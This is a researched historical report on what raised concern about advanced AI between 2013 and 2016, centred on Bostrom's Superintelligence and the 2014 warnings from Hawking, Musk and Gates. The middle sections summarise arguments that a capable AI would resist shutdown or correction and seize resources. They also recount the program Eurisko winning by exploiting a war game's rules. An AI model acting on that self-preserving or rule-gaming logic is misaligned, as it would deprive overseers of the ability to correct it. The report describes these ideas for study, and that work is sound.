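# Possible turning points in concern about advanced AI before ChatGPT

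## The question and the starting point in 2013

Concern about advanced artificial intelligence is the worry that AI systems as capable as people, or more capable, could do severe and perhaps irreversible harm. The idea is old. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion", and that people could then only hope it stayed docile enough to control. For decades the thought lived mainly in science fiction and in the writing of futurists. By the end of the 2010s, well-known scientists, company founders and large donors discussed it in public. Four events are the usual candidates for what changed:

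- 2014: the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*, and the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk issue public warnings about AI.
- January 2015: researchers and founders hold a closed conference in Puerto Rico, and an open letter calls for research to keep AI "robust and beneficial".
- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.
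- February to November 2019: the company OpenAI announces GPT-2, a program that writes text, and carries out a staged release, publishing smaller versions before larger ones, with time in between to look for harm.

This report compares all four events with OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. In the year after the release, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, campaigners called for a pause in AI development, the United States government issued an executive order on AI, and 28 countries signed a declaration at an international AI safety summit in Britain. Nothing on that scale followed the earlier events, so any effect they had must be found in smaller developments, such as a grant, a new research group or a change of mind.

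People argue over which events were turning points partly for a practical reason. Those who think a risk is neglected want to know what made others take it seriously, so that they can do more of it. If Bostrom's book persuaded people, donors should fund scholarship. If the Puerto Rico meeting did, persuading eminent researchers in private is better than seeking publicity. If AlphaGo or GPT-2 did, people respond mostly to what machines can do, and advocates can do little except prepare for the next demonstration.

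Early judgments about what had raised concern often came from people involved. In its annual report, *2014 review* (2015), MIRI, a Californian institute that works on AI risk, credits Bostrom, Hawking, Musk and two new organisations with a massive increase in outreach on its concerns. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023), a scholarly history, says only that publicity around the book "may have contributed" to the growth in research and funding that followed.

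People who say they worry about AI often worry about different things, so some terms need defining. *Superintelligence* means a system that far exceeds humans in almost all cognitive tasks. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems, whereas *misuse* is harm that people do on purpose with an AI system. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. *Alignment* is the problem of making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. *AI safety* is the broadest term and covers research and policy meant to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm. Surveys define it so differently that their results are hard to compare. In 2013 many of the people working on AI safety still called it "Friendly AI".

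### Who worried in 2013

The people concerned about advanced AI were a small circle of philosophers, mathematicians and independent theorists. The *Timeline of AI safety* names the investors Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders in the years up to 2012, and describes close ties to transhumanism, a movement to overcome human biological limits through technology.

Their central argument, as Burden reconstructs it, treated an advanced AI as a rational agent that picks whatever actions best serve its goal. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro pointed out in 2008 that such an agent cannot reach any goal if someone switches it off, and that it can reach most goals more easily with more resources. So it has a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, whatever its designers asked for. Bostrom added that high intelligence is compatible with any goal, so greater intelligence would not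 by itself make a machine benevolent. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have reason to resist correction. This reasoning was about hypothetical machines, and hardly any of it rested on experiments with real ones.

The oldest organisation was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, which the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, originally to build a safe superintelligence. For years it did mostly outreach, and it turned to technical research only in early 2013. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, it ended that year with five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher. It held five workshops, attended by 35 researchers. Fifteen had doctorates, including nine in mathematics and four in computer science. Only three of the 35 held a university post at the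 level of assistant professor or above. MIRI's finances were also precarious. It raised about $1.24 million in 2014, slightly less than in 2013, but roughly $525,000 of the 2013 total was a single gift from a new donor, the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb.

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which he founded at Oxford in 2005, had the prestige of a university and covered a wider range of subjects. Sandberg (2024), one of its researchers, recalls in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that in its early years the institute had three salaried research staff besides the director and focused on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk, and its chapter on AI outgrew the original plan and became *Superintelligence*. People at an FHI conference in January 2011 already had an early manuscript. The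 institute hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Its main funder, the Oxford Martin School, provided £1.3 million for 2006 to 2012 and another £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, which also had to fund work on subjects other than AI.

At Cambridge there was little yet beyond an announcement. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER 2021) traces its origin to a 2011 conversation in a Copenhagen taxi between the philosopher Huw Price and Tallinn, who then brought in the astronomer Martin Rees. The founders went public in November 2012. They then had neither premises nor long-term funding, according to the *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, and they spent much of 2013 applying for grants with help from FHI. A decade earlier, Burden notes, Rees had placed the best-known prophets of superintelligence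 at or beyond the "visionary fringe". He may not have changed his mind about them, since the new centre was also to study pandemics and other dangers, but he was now willing to put his name to an institute that would study AI.

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) estimates that MIRI and FHI did almost all AI safety work in 2014 and spent $1.75 million between them, a sum that grew several times over in the next few years. The estimate counts only groups that explicitly aimed to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. It leaves out mainstream computer science that might have turned out to help, such as work on proving that software behaves as specified. *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, gives each institute an annual budget of about $1 million, which is roughly consistent if FHI spent part of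 its money on other work. By either estimate, the field spent less per year than an average university department.

### How AI researchers saw them

Much of the evidence on this comes from the people whom AI researchers doubted. Sandberg recalls that practitioners were sceptical that there was any real science in AI safety, and says that FHI's staff began to publish at AI conferences partly in response. MIRI reports that the main complaint from the top researchers it wanted as collaborators was that its work was too informal or unclear to be worth their effort. Its research agenda also put little weight on deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that was taking over the field from 2012, so it overlapped little with most of these researchers' daily work. GiveWell, which had less of a stake, began its inquiry by trying to find out why mainstream computer scientists had engaged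 so little with the arguments, and judged that they gave the subject only limited attention before the open letter of 2015.

Exceptions included Demis Hassabis, who had just co-founded DeepMind when he spoke at FHI's conference in 2011, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, who gave the keynote at another Oxford meeting in September 2013. *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (Pueyo, 2018) cites a survey of experts that Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, in which the median respondent gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. These forecasts cover only capability, and a person can expect such machines within a few decades without fearing them.

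The best record of what leading researchers thought is one they wrote themselves a few years earlier. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the main professional society, commissioned a panel on long-term AI futures. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Andrew Ng. They split into three groups, on long-term outcomes, shorter-term problems, and ethics and law. After months of discussion by email and telephone, they met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The organizers chose Asilomar because biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA, the technique of splicing genes.

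*AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009), the co-chairs' interim report, described the panel as sceptical about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". The co-chairs also noted that the biologists in 1975 had faced sudden advances and a moratorium on their own experiments, whereas AI researchers themselves called the pace of their field somewhat disappointing.

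The report took some concerns seriously. The members agreed that it would be valuable to do more research on verifying what complex systems might do, and some wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that researchers could study its likelihood. They were more willing to worry about misuse. They could easily imagine malicious software that learned about its victims over long periods, and wanted defensive research before anyone built it. Concern about AI existed within the profession in 2009, but most of it was not about loss of control.

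Early in 2014 Horvitz proposed that Stanford University set up a hundred-year programme to study AI's effects. Stanford accepted in June, shortly before Bostrom's book came out, so the book cannot have caused the programme's creation. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) presents the programme as a continuation of the AAAI panel's work. Loss of control is one of its eighteen topics, and Horvitz wants it studied even if the anxiety proves unwarranted, since research might show the feared outcomes to be infeasible. This position is noticeably less reassuring than the panel's in 2009.

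### Focusing events and open windows

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for an occurrence that suddenly pushes a problem on to the public agenda. John Kingdon introduced it in 1984, as part of a theory of why governments take up some issues and ignore others. He borrowed from an earlier model of organisations in which problems, solutions and decision-makers move separately and meet unpredictably, as Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains. Kingdon described three streams: problems that compete for attention, policies that specialists have ready, and politics, meaning the public mood, interest groups and who holds office. Change becomes possible when the three come together, usually briefly, in what he called a window of opportunity, so attention alone is not enough.

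Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, for a disaster, a symbol that catches on, or a politician's personal experience. Thomas Birkland gave the term a stricter definition in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) quotes his definition in full. A potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, and it does harm or reveals the possibility of future harm. The harm falls, or could fall, on a definable place or community, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. The event is called "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will draw. Birkland's *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time* (2019) adds that the term mostly describes something unexpected that the main players could not have planned for their own advantage, which rules out a protest rally.

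The standard example of an event that changed policy is the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, which broke a long deadlock in the United States Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings, by contrast, repeatedly draw attention but seldom change the law. DeLeo and colleagues also cite research in which single events tended not to create opportunities for policy change, and experience with a problem had to build up first.

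None of the four AI candidates fits Birkland's definition well. A book is not sudden, since readers, reviewers and officials come to it over months, and Bostrom's had circulated in draft for years. His book and the warnings from Hawking and Musk look more like what Kingdon called symbols, which he thought reinforce something already under way more often than they start it. The Puerto Rico conference took place behind closed doors, so the public could not learn of it at the same time as everyone else. The open letter was public, but its organisers chose its wording and timing.

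AlphaGo's victory was sudden in the relevant sense, because the match took place at a set time and the result was a surprise, and a worldwide audience watched it live. But it harmed nobody, and seeing a danger in a board game took several further steps of reasoning. GPT-2 comes closest to meeting the harm criterion, because Birkland counts potential harm and OpenAI cited misuse as its reason for withholding the full model. But the harm remained hypothetical, and OpenAI, which raised the alarm, had also built the system and planned the announcement. Much of the dispute that followed was about publication norms, the shared expectations about which results, code and models researchers should make public.

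An event can have an effect without meeting the definition of a focusing event. DeLeo and colleagues conclude that COVID-19 was not one in the classic sense, because it was not sudden, did not surprise experts and was not confined to one place, but it still dominated the agendas of Congress and the press. The theory also grew out of the study of disasters and legislatures, while a billionaire can read a book and donate money without waiting for a window of opportunity.

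The theory applies most directly to governments. In 2013 the policy stream for loss of control contained almost no proposals. MIRI's open problems were questions in mathematical logic and decision theory, and no minister could have adopted them as a programme. If a shock had come that year, few people would already have recognised the problem, and governments would have had almost no solution ready to adopt.

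### Five tests for a catalyst

The concept of a *catalyst* is looser than that of a focusing event and suits the question better. A catalyst is an event that made concern rise sooner or further than it otherwise would have. Five tests help distinguish a catalyst from an event that merely coincided with a rise in concern.

The simplest test of a turning point is whether concern rose after the event and not before. FHI's turn to AI in 2011, the Cambridge announcement of 2012 and Stanford's decision of June 2014 all came before the book, which is evidence against crediting it with everything that happened in the middle of the decade.

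The mechanism, or how the event reached people, also matters. A donor who read the book, said it persuaded him and then made a grant is much better evidence of influence than two trends that rise together. But testimony can be unreliable, because people like to credit a respectable book for their views and organisers like to believe their conferences were successful.

People who argue that an event was a turning point most often skip the question of which audience it affected. The press and public, governments, machine learning researchers, and funders and founders read different things and respond to different pressures, so an event can influence one group without influencing the other three. A claim that an event "changed the conversation" can't be checked unless we know which group is meant.

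An effect should also last, but attention usually doesn't. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle in which the public discovers a problem, becomes alarmed, begins to see what solving it would cost, and loses interest. Birkland looked for the effects of disasters over the two years after them. For AI, lasting effects are easier to find in institutions than in counts of articles, because institutions go on paying salaries after the headlines stop.

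The hardest test is what would have happened without the event. Bart Selman, the AAAI panel's other co-chair, offers a rival explanation for the whole period. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, he recalls that its members had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist, and says that a good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their view. He lists a series of events, mainly that machine perception had finally begun to work, with computers starting to see and hear. If he is right, concern among researchers would have grown in those years even without a bestseller, though perhaps more slowly.

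A steady trend of that kind can easily pass for the effect of an event. Suppose that a newspaper's articles about AI risk grow by exactly 40% every year, and that a famous book appears on the first day of 2014 and has no influence whatever. The figures are invented:

| Year | Articles | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | – |
| 2011 | 140 | 40 |
| 2012 | 196 | 56 |
| 2013 | 274 | 78 |
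| 2014 | 384 | 110 |
| 2015 | 538 | 154 |
| 2016 | 753 | 215 |

The paper ran an average of 203 articles a year in the three years before the book and 558 a year in the three years from its publication, so coverage nearly tripled. But the same comparison would show a near-tripling around any other date, because three years of 40% annual growth multiply any starting figure by about 2.7. The yearly increases are misleading in the same way, since they get larger each year and coverage seems to take off just when the book appears.

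A fairer comparison extends the earlier growth rate, which predicts 384 articles for 2014. If the paper had printed 500, the book could have caused at most the extra 116, not the full rise of 226 over 2013. Something else that happened that year might have caused even those 116.

Real data make turning points even harder to identify. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026) charts the field's recorded events by year and shows very few until 2012 and 2013, then a sharp rise from 2015 to 2017. It also warns that the height of the curve reflects how densely its compiler collected events, not how much work people did. The candidate turning points are also close together. Bostrom's book came about six months before the Puerto Rico letter, and AlphaGo's match came fourteen months after the letter, so a series with one figure per year can hardly separate the effects of the first two.

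## The case for Superintelligence and the 2014 warnings

Before 2014, academics had a reason to avoid the subject of superintelligent machines, because they did not want to be mistaken for cranks. "Traditionally, this topic domain has been occupied by cranks," Bostrom told *The New Yorker*. The case for 2014 as the turning point is that his book *Superintelligence* made the subject respectable. Oxford University Press published it in July, and within seven months Musk, Hawking and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates had all said publicly that they were worried.

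*The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), the profile that came out of that interview, describes Bostrom's rise in standing by November 2015. *Superintelligence*, a dense philosophical treatise, had become a *New York Times* best-seller. Peter Singer and Derek Parfit, two leading moral philosophers, had received it as an important work. Bostrom lectured abroad nearly every month, and he spoke at Google's headquarters and to a presidential commission in Washington, among other audiences. His supporters compared the book to *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, which helped start the environmental movement.

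### The argument step by step

Bostrom argues in steps, and a reader can accept some and reject others. He begins with timing, reviewing expert opinion and concluding that human-level machine intelligence has "a fairly sizeable chance" of arriving by the middle of the century, and some chance of arriving much sooner or much later. Brundage (2015), a researcher at Arizona State University, praises this part as clear and level-headed in the review *Taking superintelligence seriously*. Bostrom also considers other routes to greater-than-human intelligence, such as genetic enhancement, computer emulations of human brains, and direct links between brains and machines, but he thinks AI is the most likely. People can copy a program, edit it, and give it more memory or processors, none of which is easy with a brain.

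Bostrom expects progress to continue past the human level. Following Yudkowsky, he suggests that the gap in intelligence between a village idiot and Einstein is small compared with the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Researchers might therefore spend decades bringing a machine up to the level of a mouse, then a chimpanzee, then a dull human, without anything happening that would alarm anyone, and then find that it passes the cleverest humans soon afterwards.

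For the speed of that last stretch Bostrom gives a simple formula. The rate at which a system's intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving it, which he calls optimization power, divided by the difficulty of improving it, which he calls recalcitrance. With *I* for intelligence, *O* for optimization power and *R* for recalcitrance:

*dI/dt = O / R*

While human engineers do the work, *O* depends on the size and budget of their team. Past what Bostrom calls the crossover point, the system can do most of the work on itself, and *O* grows with *I*. Suppose that *O = cI*, with *c* and *R* constant. Intelligence then grows exponentially, doubling every (*R/c*) × ln 2 units of time. If *R* falls because each improvement makes the next one easier, growth is faster still. But if *R* rises in proportion to *I*, this cancels the growth in *O*, and intelligence grows only linearly.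 Whether there is an explosion therefore depends largely on how recalcitrance behaves around the human level, which nobody had measured.

Bostrom does not rule out a slow rise to superintelligence, but he thinks a fast or moderate one deserves serious attention because people would have little time to find and correct their mistakes. One project might also get so far ahead of the others that its system could achieve its goals, whatever they were, across the whole world.

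The doubters whom Brundage quotes mostly attacked this part of the argument. The economist Robin Hanson replied that "intelligence" is only a name for skill at many separate mental tasks, so there is no one place to improve it. He also could not see how a single project would outrun the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who worked through the book chapter by chapter, found surprisingly little evidence that spending more on a technology makes it advance much faster, which suggests that a large increase in *O* might achieve less than the formula implies. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thought that growing complexity might one day stall AI's progress, which in the formula would make *R* rise sharply. He pointed out that whales and elephants have bigger brains than we do and are not superintelligent. Brundage, who admired the book, agreed that it "hardly settles the issue".

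What goals such a system would have is a separate question from speed. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that high intelligence is compatible with any goal, and it depends on treating intelligence as only the ability to achieve goals. Brundage's example is an agent as clever as Einstein whose only goal is to count the blades of grass in a yard. That goal would be bizarre in a person, but it involves no contradiction, and a machine's designers could give it goals that make no sense for a person.

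Under Bostrom's *instrumental convergence thesis*, even a machine that counts grass could be dangerous. The thesis extends Omohundro's point about self-protection and resources by adding three more aims that help with almost any final goal: keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, and improving one's technology. An agent has a reason to keep its goals because a version of itself with different goals would no longer work towards the present ones. Even without hating anyone, a system with a badly chosen goal would therefore have reason to resist being switched off or corrected. It would also have a use for the land, energy and materials on which people depend.

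Bostrom thinks the remaining option, giving a superintelligence the right goal, is much harder than it sounds, because by default it would do what people asked for, not what they wished they had asked for. His colleague Stuart Armstrong gave the example of a machine told to keep humans safe and happy, which might "entomb everyone in concrete coffins on heroin drips". Khatchadourian describes a milder, real case. In 1981, a program called Eurisko taught itself a naval war game over some ten thousand practice matches, then won a national tournament with a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them meant as cannon fodder. Its human opponents got the rules changed, but Eurisko won again the next year by making its damaged ships sink themselves. Bostrom worries about systems that leave people no chance to change the rules.

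Bostrom examines the obvious safeguards and finds most of them surprisingly dangerous. An "oracle" that only answers questions, for example, might still contain processes that pursue goals to find the answers. He concludes that disaster is the likely outcome unless people take great care beforehand, and that learning to control a superintelligence may take longer than building one. The book opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl as their protector but put off learning how to tame owls until they have found an egg.

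### What the book added

Few of the individual ideas in *Superintelligence* were new, since Good, Omohundro and Yudkowsky had put forward the main ones years before. Khatchadourian says the book does not aim at "deep originality" and that Bostrom's contribution was to bring the rigour of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academic life. Brundage judges the book more up to date, clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than any of the earlier literature, which he identifies as conference papers, wide-ranging edited volumes and books by journalists.

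The book's lack of originality is a weak objection to calling it a catalyst, since an event can raise concern without contributing a new idea. More importantly, Bostrom needed his readers to accept very little. He argued against what he called the "null hypothesis", the view that people need not take the future risks of AI seriously today. Brundage thought that the book demolished this view even though it left the likelihood of an intelligence explosion open. Someone who doubted half the steps in the argument could still conclude that the subject deserved a few research positions. Bostrom's tone also helped, as he wrote that many of the book's points were "probably wrong" and that he did not know which ones.

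The book offered governments much less. Bostrom proposes slowing down dangerous technologies, speeding up protective ones, and developing superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Brundage found these principles hard to dispute but also hard to apply. Bostrom gives little guidance on which technologies to slow down, and he does not explain how competing companies might come to cooperate on safety. In Kingdon's terms, the book added a great deal to the problem stream but very little to the policy stream, since it contained few measures that a government could adopt.

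### The warnings in order

The famous warnings began before *Superintelligence* went on sale. On 19 April 2014, by Pueyo's chronology, the *Huffington Post* ran an article by Hawking, Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate. A version for British readers followed on 1 May. Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Stephen Hawking*, used the Hollywood film *Transcendence* to warn that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". They said that if an alien civilisation announced it would arrive in a few decades, we would not just promise to leave the lights on, but that this was more or less how people were treating AI. The full text in The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* cites Good's 1965 paper but does not mention Bostrom's forthcoming book. In it, they complained that little serious research was going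 on outside four non-profit institutes, including Bostrom's.

In early August 2014, Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence* in a post and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, dates the post 3 August, while Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) gives 2 August, probably because of time zones. In a second post, Musk hoped that humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to a larger one. According to ABC News' *What Elon Musk Says Could Be More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons* (2014), Musk posted after reading the book, which was not due out in the United States until 1 September.

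Musk went further on 24 October, when he answered an audience question at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) conference. He said that if he had to guess at humanity's biggest existential threat, it was probably AI, and that he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight, perhaps international. He added that "we are summoning the demon", and likened AI developers to the man in stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. Live Science also reports that he called HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, "a puppy dog" compared with the AI he had in mind.

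Hawking's best-known warning about AI dates from 2 December 2014. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes him: "The development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race." He was answering a question about an upgrade to his speech software. He said that such an AI would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete.

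Gates followed on 28 January 2015, when a Reddit user asked him in a public question-and-answer session how great an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he replied, as Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* records. He expected machines to take over many jobs first, which could be good if people managed it well, and to become intelligent enough to be a concern a few decades later. He said he agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were not concerned.

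### What the book caused and what it put into words

Only one of these statements, Musk's August post, names the book, but journalists soon treated all of them as results of it. On the day of Gates's answer, The Fiscal Times (2015) said that Musk's worries, which Gates had endorsed, were based on Bostrom's work. The dates don't support the claim that Musk's worries came from Bostrom.

Musk was worried about AI two years before the book came out. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), an extract from Isaacson's biography of Musk, traces the worry to a conversation with Hassabis at Musk's rocket factory in 2012. Musk said that he wanted to reach Mars in case a war, an asteroid or the collapse of civilisation ended human life on Earth. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list. Musk was silent for almost a minute, decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested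 $5 million in DeepMind to monitor its work. At his birthday party in 2013, he argued with Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, that AI might make humanity irrelevant or extinct. Page called him a "specist", meaning someone prejudiced in favour of his own species.

Hassabis had spoken at Bostrom's institute in 2011, so some of the Oxford thinking may have reached Musk through him. That would make Bostrom's circle an influence on Musk, but it would not make 2014 the turning point. Musk's public language sharpened quickly that year. In June he told CNBC that there was "potentially a dangerous outcome there", in August he said AI might be worse than nuclear weapons, and by October he was calling it the biggest existential threat. But he had talked of extinction in private since at least 2013. *Superintelligence* probably made it easier for him to talk that way in public, because he could now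 cite an Oxford professor who had made the argument at length.

Hawking's case is clearer because his April article came out about three months before the book. A University of Cambridge (2014) notice posted on 6 May lists him, Tegmark and Russell as advisory board members of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. His December warning added a more quotable sentence but little else to the article he had signed in April.

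Gates is the most likely of the three to have been influenced by the book. He later recommended it, and in a talk in China he said of people who saw no problem, "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" But he gave his Reddit answer in the same month as the Puerto Rico conference and its open letter, and the person he credited in it was Musk.

Even the vocabulary is hard to trace to Bostrom's book. Gates's "super intelligence" and Musk's "digital superintelligence" resemble its title, but Gates was repeating a word from the question he had been asked. The physicists had also got the word into a mass-market publication before the book did, when the *Huffington Post* used "superintelligent machines" in the headline of Hawking's article in April. The book certainly helped the word to spread, though.

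Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, a column from the second half of 2015, instead says that Gates, Hawking and Musk were all responding to the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had co-founded in 2014. This fits Hawking fairly well, since Tegmark was his co-author, but it can't explain the origin of Musk's concern, which is older than the institute. Still, Tegmark was organising the people concerned about AI in the same months that people were reading Bostrom.

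### Whom did it persuade?

It is much easier to find people who endorsed the book than people whose minds it changed. Musk told people to read it but did not say that it had changed his mind. Bostrom said in a 2015 interview that his ideas had gained traction at big technology companies, but he is not the best judge of his own influence.

The closest thing to testimony comes from Nate Soares, MIRI's new director, who was already convinced. In July 2015 he looked back on the year since the book's publication in a MIRI piece titled *An Astounding Year*. He wrote that when the book appeared, long-term questions about AI were "simply not a part of mainstream discussions" of its social impact, and fewer than five people worked full-time on alignment. A year later Musk, Gates and the investor Sam Altman, who was about to co-found OpenAI, were readily citing the book as a guide to the questions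 people should ask. This is a strong statement of change from a well-placed witness, but Soares dates the turning point to January 2015 in Puerto Rico rather than to the book. He had expected to spend his time there answering objections, and found that most of the researchers agreed there was work to do.

The book's main effect may have been to prepare people for a meeting. Khatchadourian's report from the Royal Society in London, where Bostrom addressed a hall full of AI researchers in 2015, gives some idea of how far that preparation went. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning, chatted with Bostrom afterwards. Hinton did not expect human-level AI before 2070, and he thought that political systems would use it to terrorise people. Bostrom asked why he did the research. "The truth is that the prospect of discovery is too sweet," Hinton answered. When Khatchadourian later asked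 him whether anyone could control such a machine, he said that less intelligent things had no good record of controlling more intelligent ones. Hinton could discuss the danger openly with Bostrom, and accept much of it, without changing what he worked on.

Famous people had warned about AI before, without much lasting result. John Brockman, the editor of the online magazine *Edge*, made this point in November 2014 in his introduction to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier 2014). He recalled a much-read article of 2000 by Bill Joy, the co-founder of Sun Microsystems, and a book by Martin Rees a few years later. Both had named advanced technology as a threat to the species. Now the topics were "back on the table again", and Brockman thought that Bostrom's book was part of the reason. The warnings of 2014 lasted longer than Joy's, possibly because the book gave worried people a text to cite and argue over.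 But AI itself had also changed by then. Khatchadourian suggests that the book drew a strong response because everyday technology had begun to look intelligent, and a treatise of the same quality published in 2004 might have found a few hundred readers.

### Mars, Frankenstein and religion

Most of those who said there was no problem worked in AI. One leading researcher, whom Khatchadourian does not name, said he didn't worry about it for the same reason he didn't worry about "overpopulation on Mars". The comparison is usually credited to Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher who had sat on the AAAI panel in 2009. It implies both that the danger is very far off and that nobody can usefully prepare for it yet, because nobody knows what the machines will be like. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex". He granted that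 the field would have to face deep philosophical questions one day, but said nobody responsible would predict "anything remotely like A.I." within five to ten years.

Brundage answers that such critics had missed the point of the book. Bostrom argued that making superintelligence safe might be so difficult that people should start work decades ahead. He did not say that it was near, so listing what current systems could not do did not answer his argument. At the Royal Society, Bostrom complained that people thought either that control was hopeless or that it would take care of itself, and that both groups concluded that no effort was necessary now.

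Russell answered with a story from physics. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford called the idea of getting power from atoms "moonshine". Leo Szilard, irritated by the remark when he read it in the newspaper the next day, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an expert can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it is a single case, chosen because the expert was wrong. AI researchers have made plenty of errors in the other direction. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, expected human-level machines "in a visible future". The sceptics' timetable turned out to be the weak part of their case. Etzioni's ten years would have ended in 2025, three years after ChatGPT came out.

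The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who worked at Microsoft, had a different complaint. He told Khatchadourian that the dispute was really "about religion, people turning to metaphysics to cope with the human condition", rather than about technology. In his *Edge* essay of 14 November 2014, Lanier says he was reacting to Hawking and Musk, whom he respected. He argues that AI in their sense did not exist and that believing in it did its own harm. The belief led to overpromising, and then to collapses in funding that ruined careers. It encouraged people to accept recommendations from algorithms that nobody had tested against any alternative. It also hid the human labour the machines relied on. Automatic translation depended on fresh examples from millions of human translators, but nobody thought of paying them because companies presented the result as an independent intelligence.

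The charge of religion has some merit as a description of where the ideas came from. Bostrom had been active among the Extropians, a group of transhumanists who hoped to abolish death, and he wore an ankle band engraved with the contact details of Alcor, an Arizona facility that is to freeze his body when he dies. But an argument isn't false just because people with unusual hopes made it first. Bostrom makes much the same point when he explains why he dislikes science fiction. He says the question is whether we have sufficient reason to believe a radical idea, not whether we can think of one. Russell put the burden of proof on the critics, saying that as far as he knew, nobody had shown that the problems Bostrom described were not real. Lanier's strongest point, about unpaid translators, could be correct even if Bostrom was right about superintelligence.

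### Did the famous names help?

A more practical complaint was that celebrities had turned a careful argument into a story about killer robots. The headlines support this. Musk's posts in August mention AI and superintelligence but not robots, yet the headline on Pasick's report attributed a comment about robots to him. In January 2015 *Business Insider* gave seven reasons why Musk was wrong to think that "Intelligent Robots Will One Day Kill Us All". Two days after Gates's answer on Reddit, Bengio's thoughtful doubts about the limits of intelligence appeared in *Popular Science* under the headline "Bill Gates Fears A.I., But A.I. Researchers Know Better". This coverage gave readers the impression that there were two sides and that everyone who understood the technology disagreed with the warnings.

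Musk shares the blame with headline writers, since he chose to mention demons and HAL 9000. At MIT he also made a sober proposal for regulatory oversight, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Elon Musk warns of existential risk from AI* quoted it in full, just before his remark about the demon.

The publicity may have turned some researchers against the subject, and Khatchadourian thought that it did some damage. He wrote that Bostrom's book had helped create a "polarized atmosphere" in which it was difficult to take a middle position in public. More and more researchers suspected that the subject raised deep questions, but they did not believe in either doom or utopia. Most were busy with privacy, unemployment, weapons and driverless cars. Bostrom was not entirely pleased by their interest in ethics, because he feared that such concerns would "swallow up" the longer-term ones.

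Bostrom's defenders blamed the media coverage. Brundage wrote that mischaracterisations of Bostrom "abound in the media" and referred readers back to the text. Bostrom also tried to reassure researchers. At the Royal Society, he avoided talk of existential risk and said that it would be tragic if machine intelligence never reached its full capacity. There is some evidence that researchers' hostility was not very strong. When Musk pledged $10 million for AI safety research in January 2015, three months after his remark about demons, researchers applied for the money and did not mock him. The money may have softened their hostility, and applying for a grant does not prove that they shared his concerns, but their applications are hard to reconcile with the idea that the celebrity warnings had made the subject untouchable.

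### How later accounts rate the book

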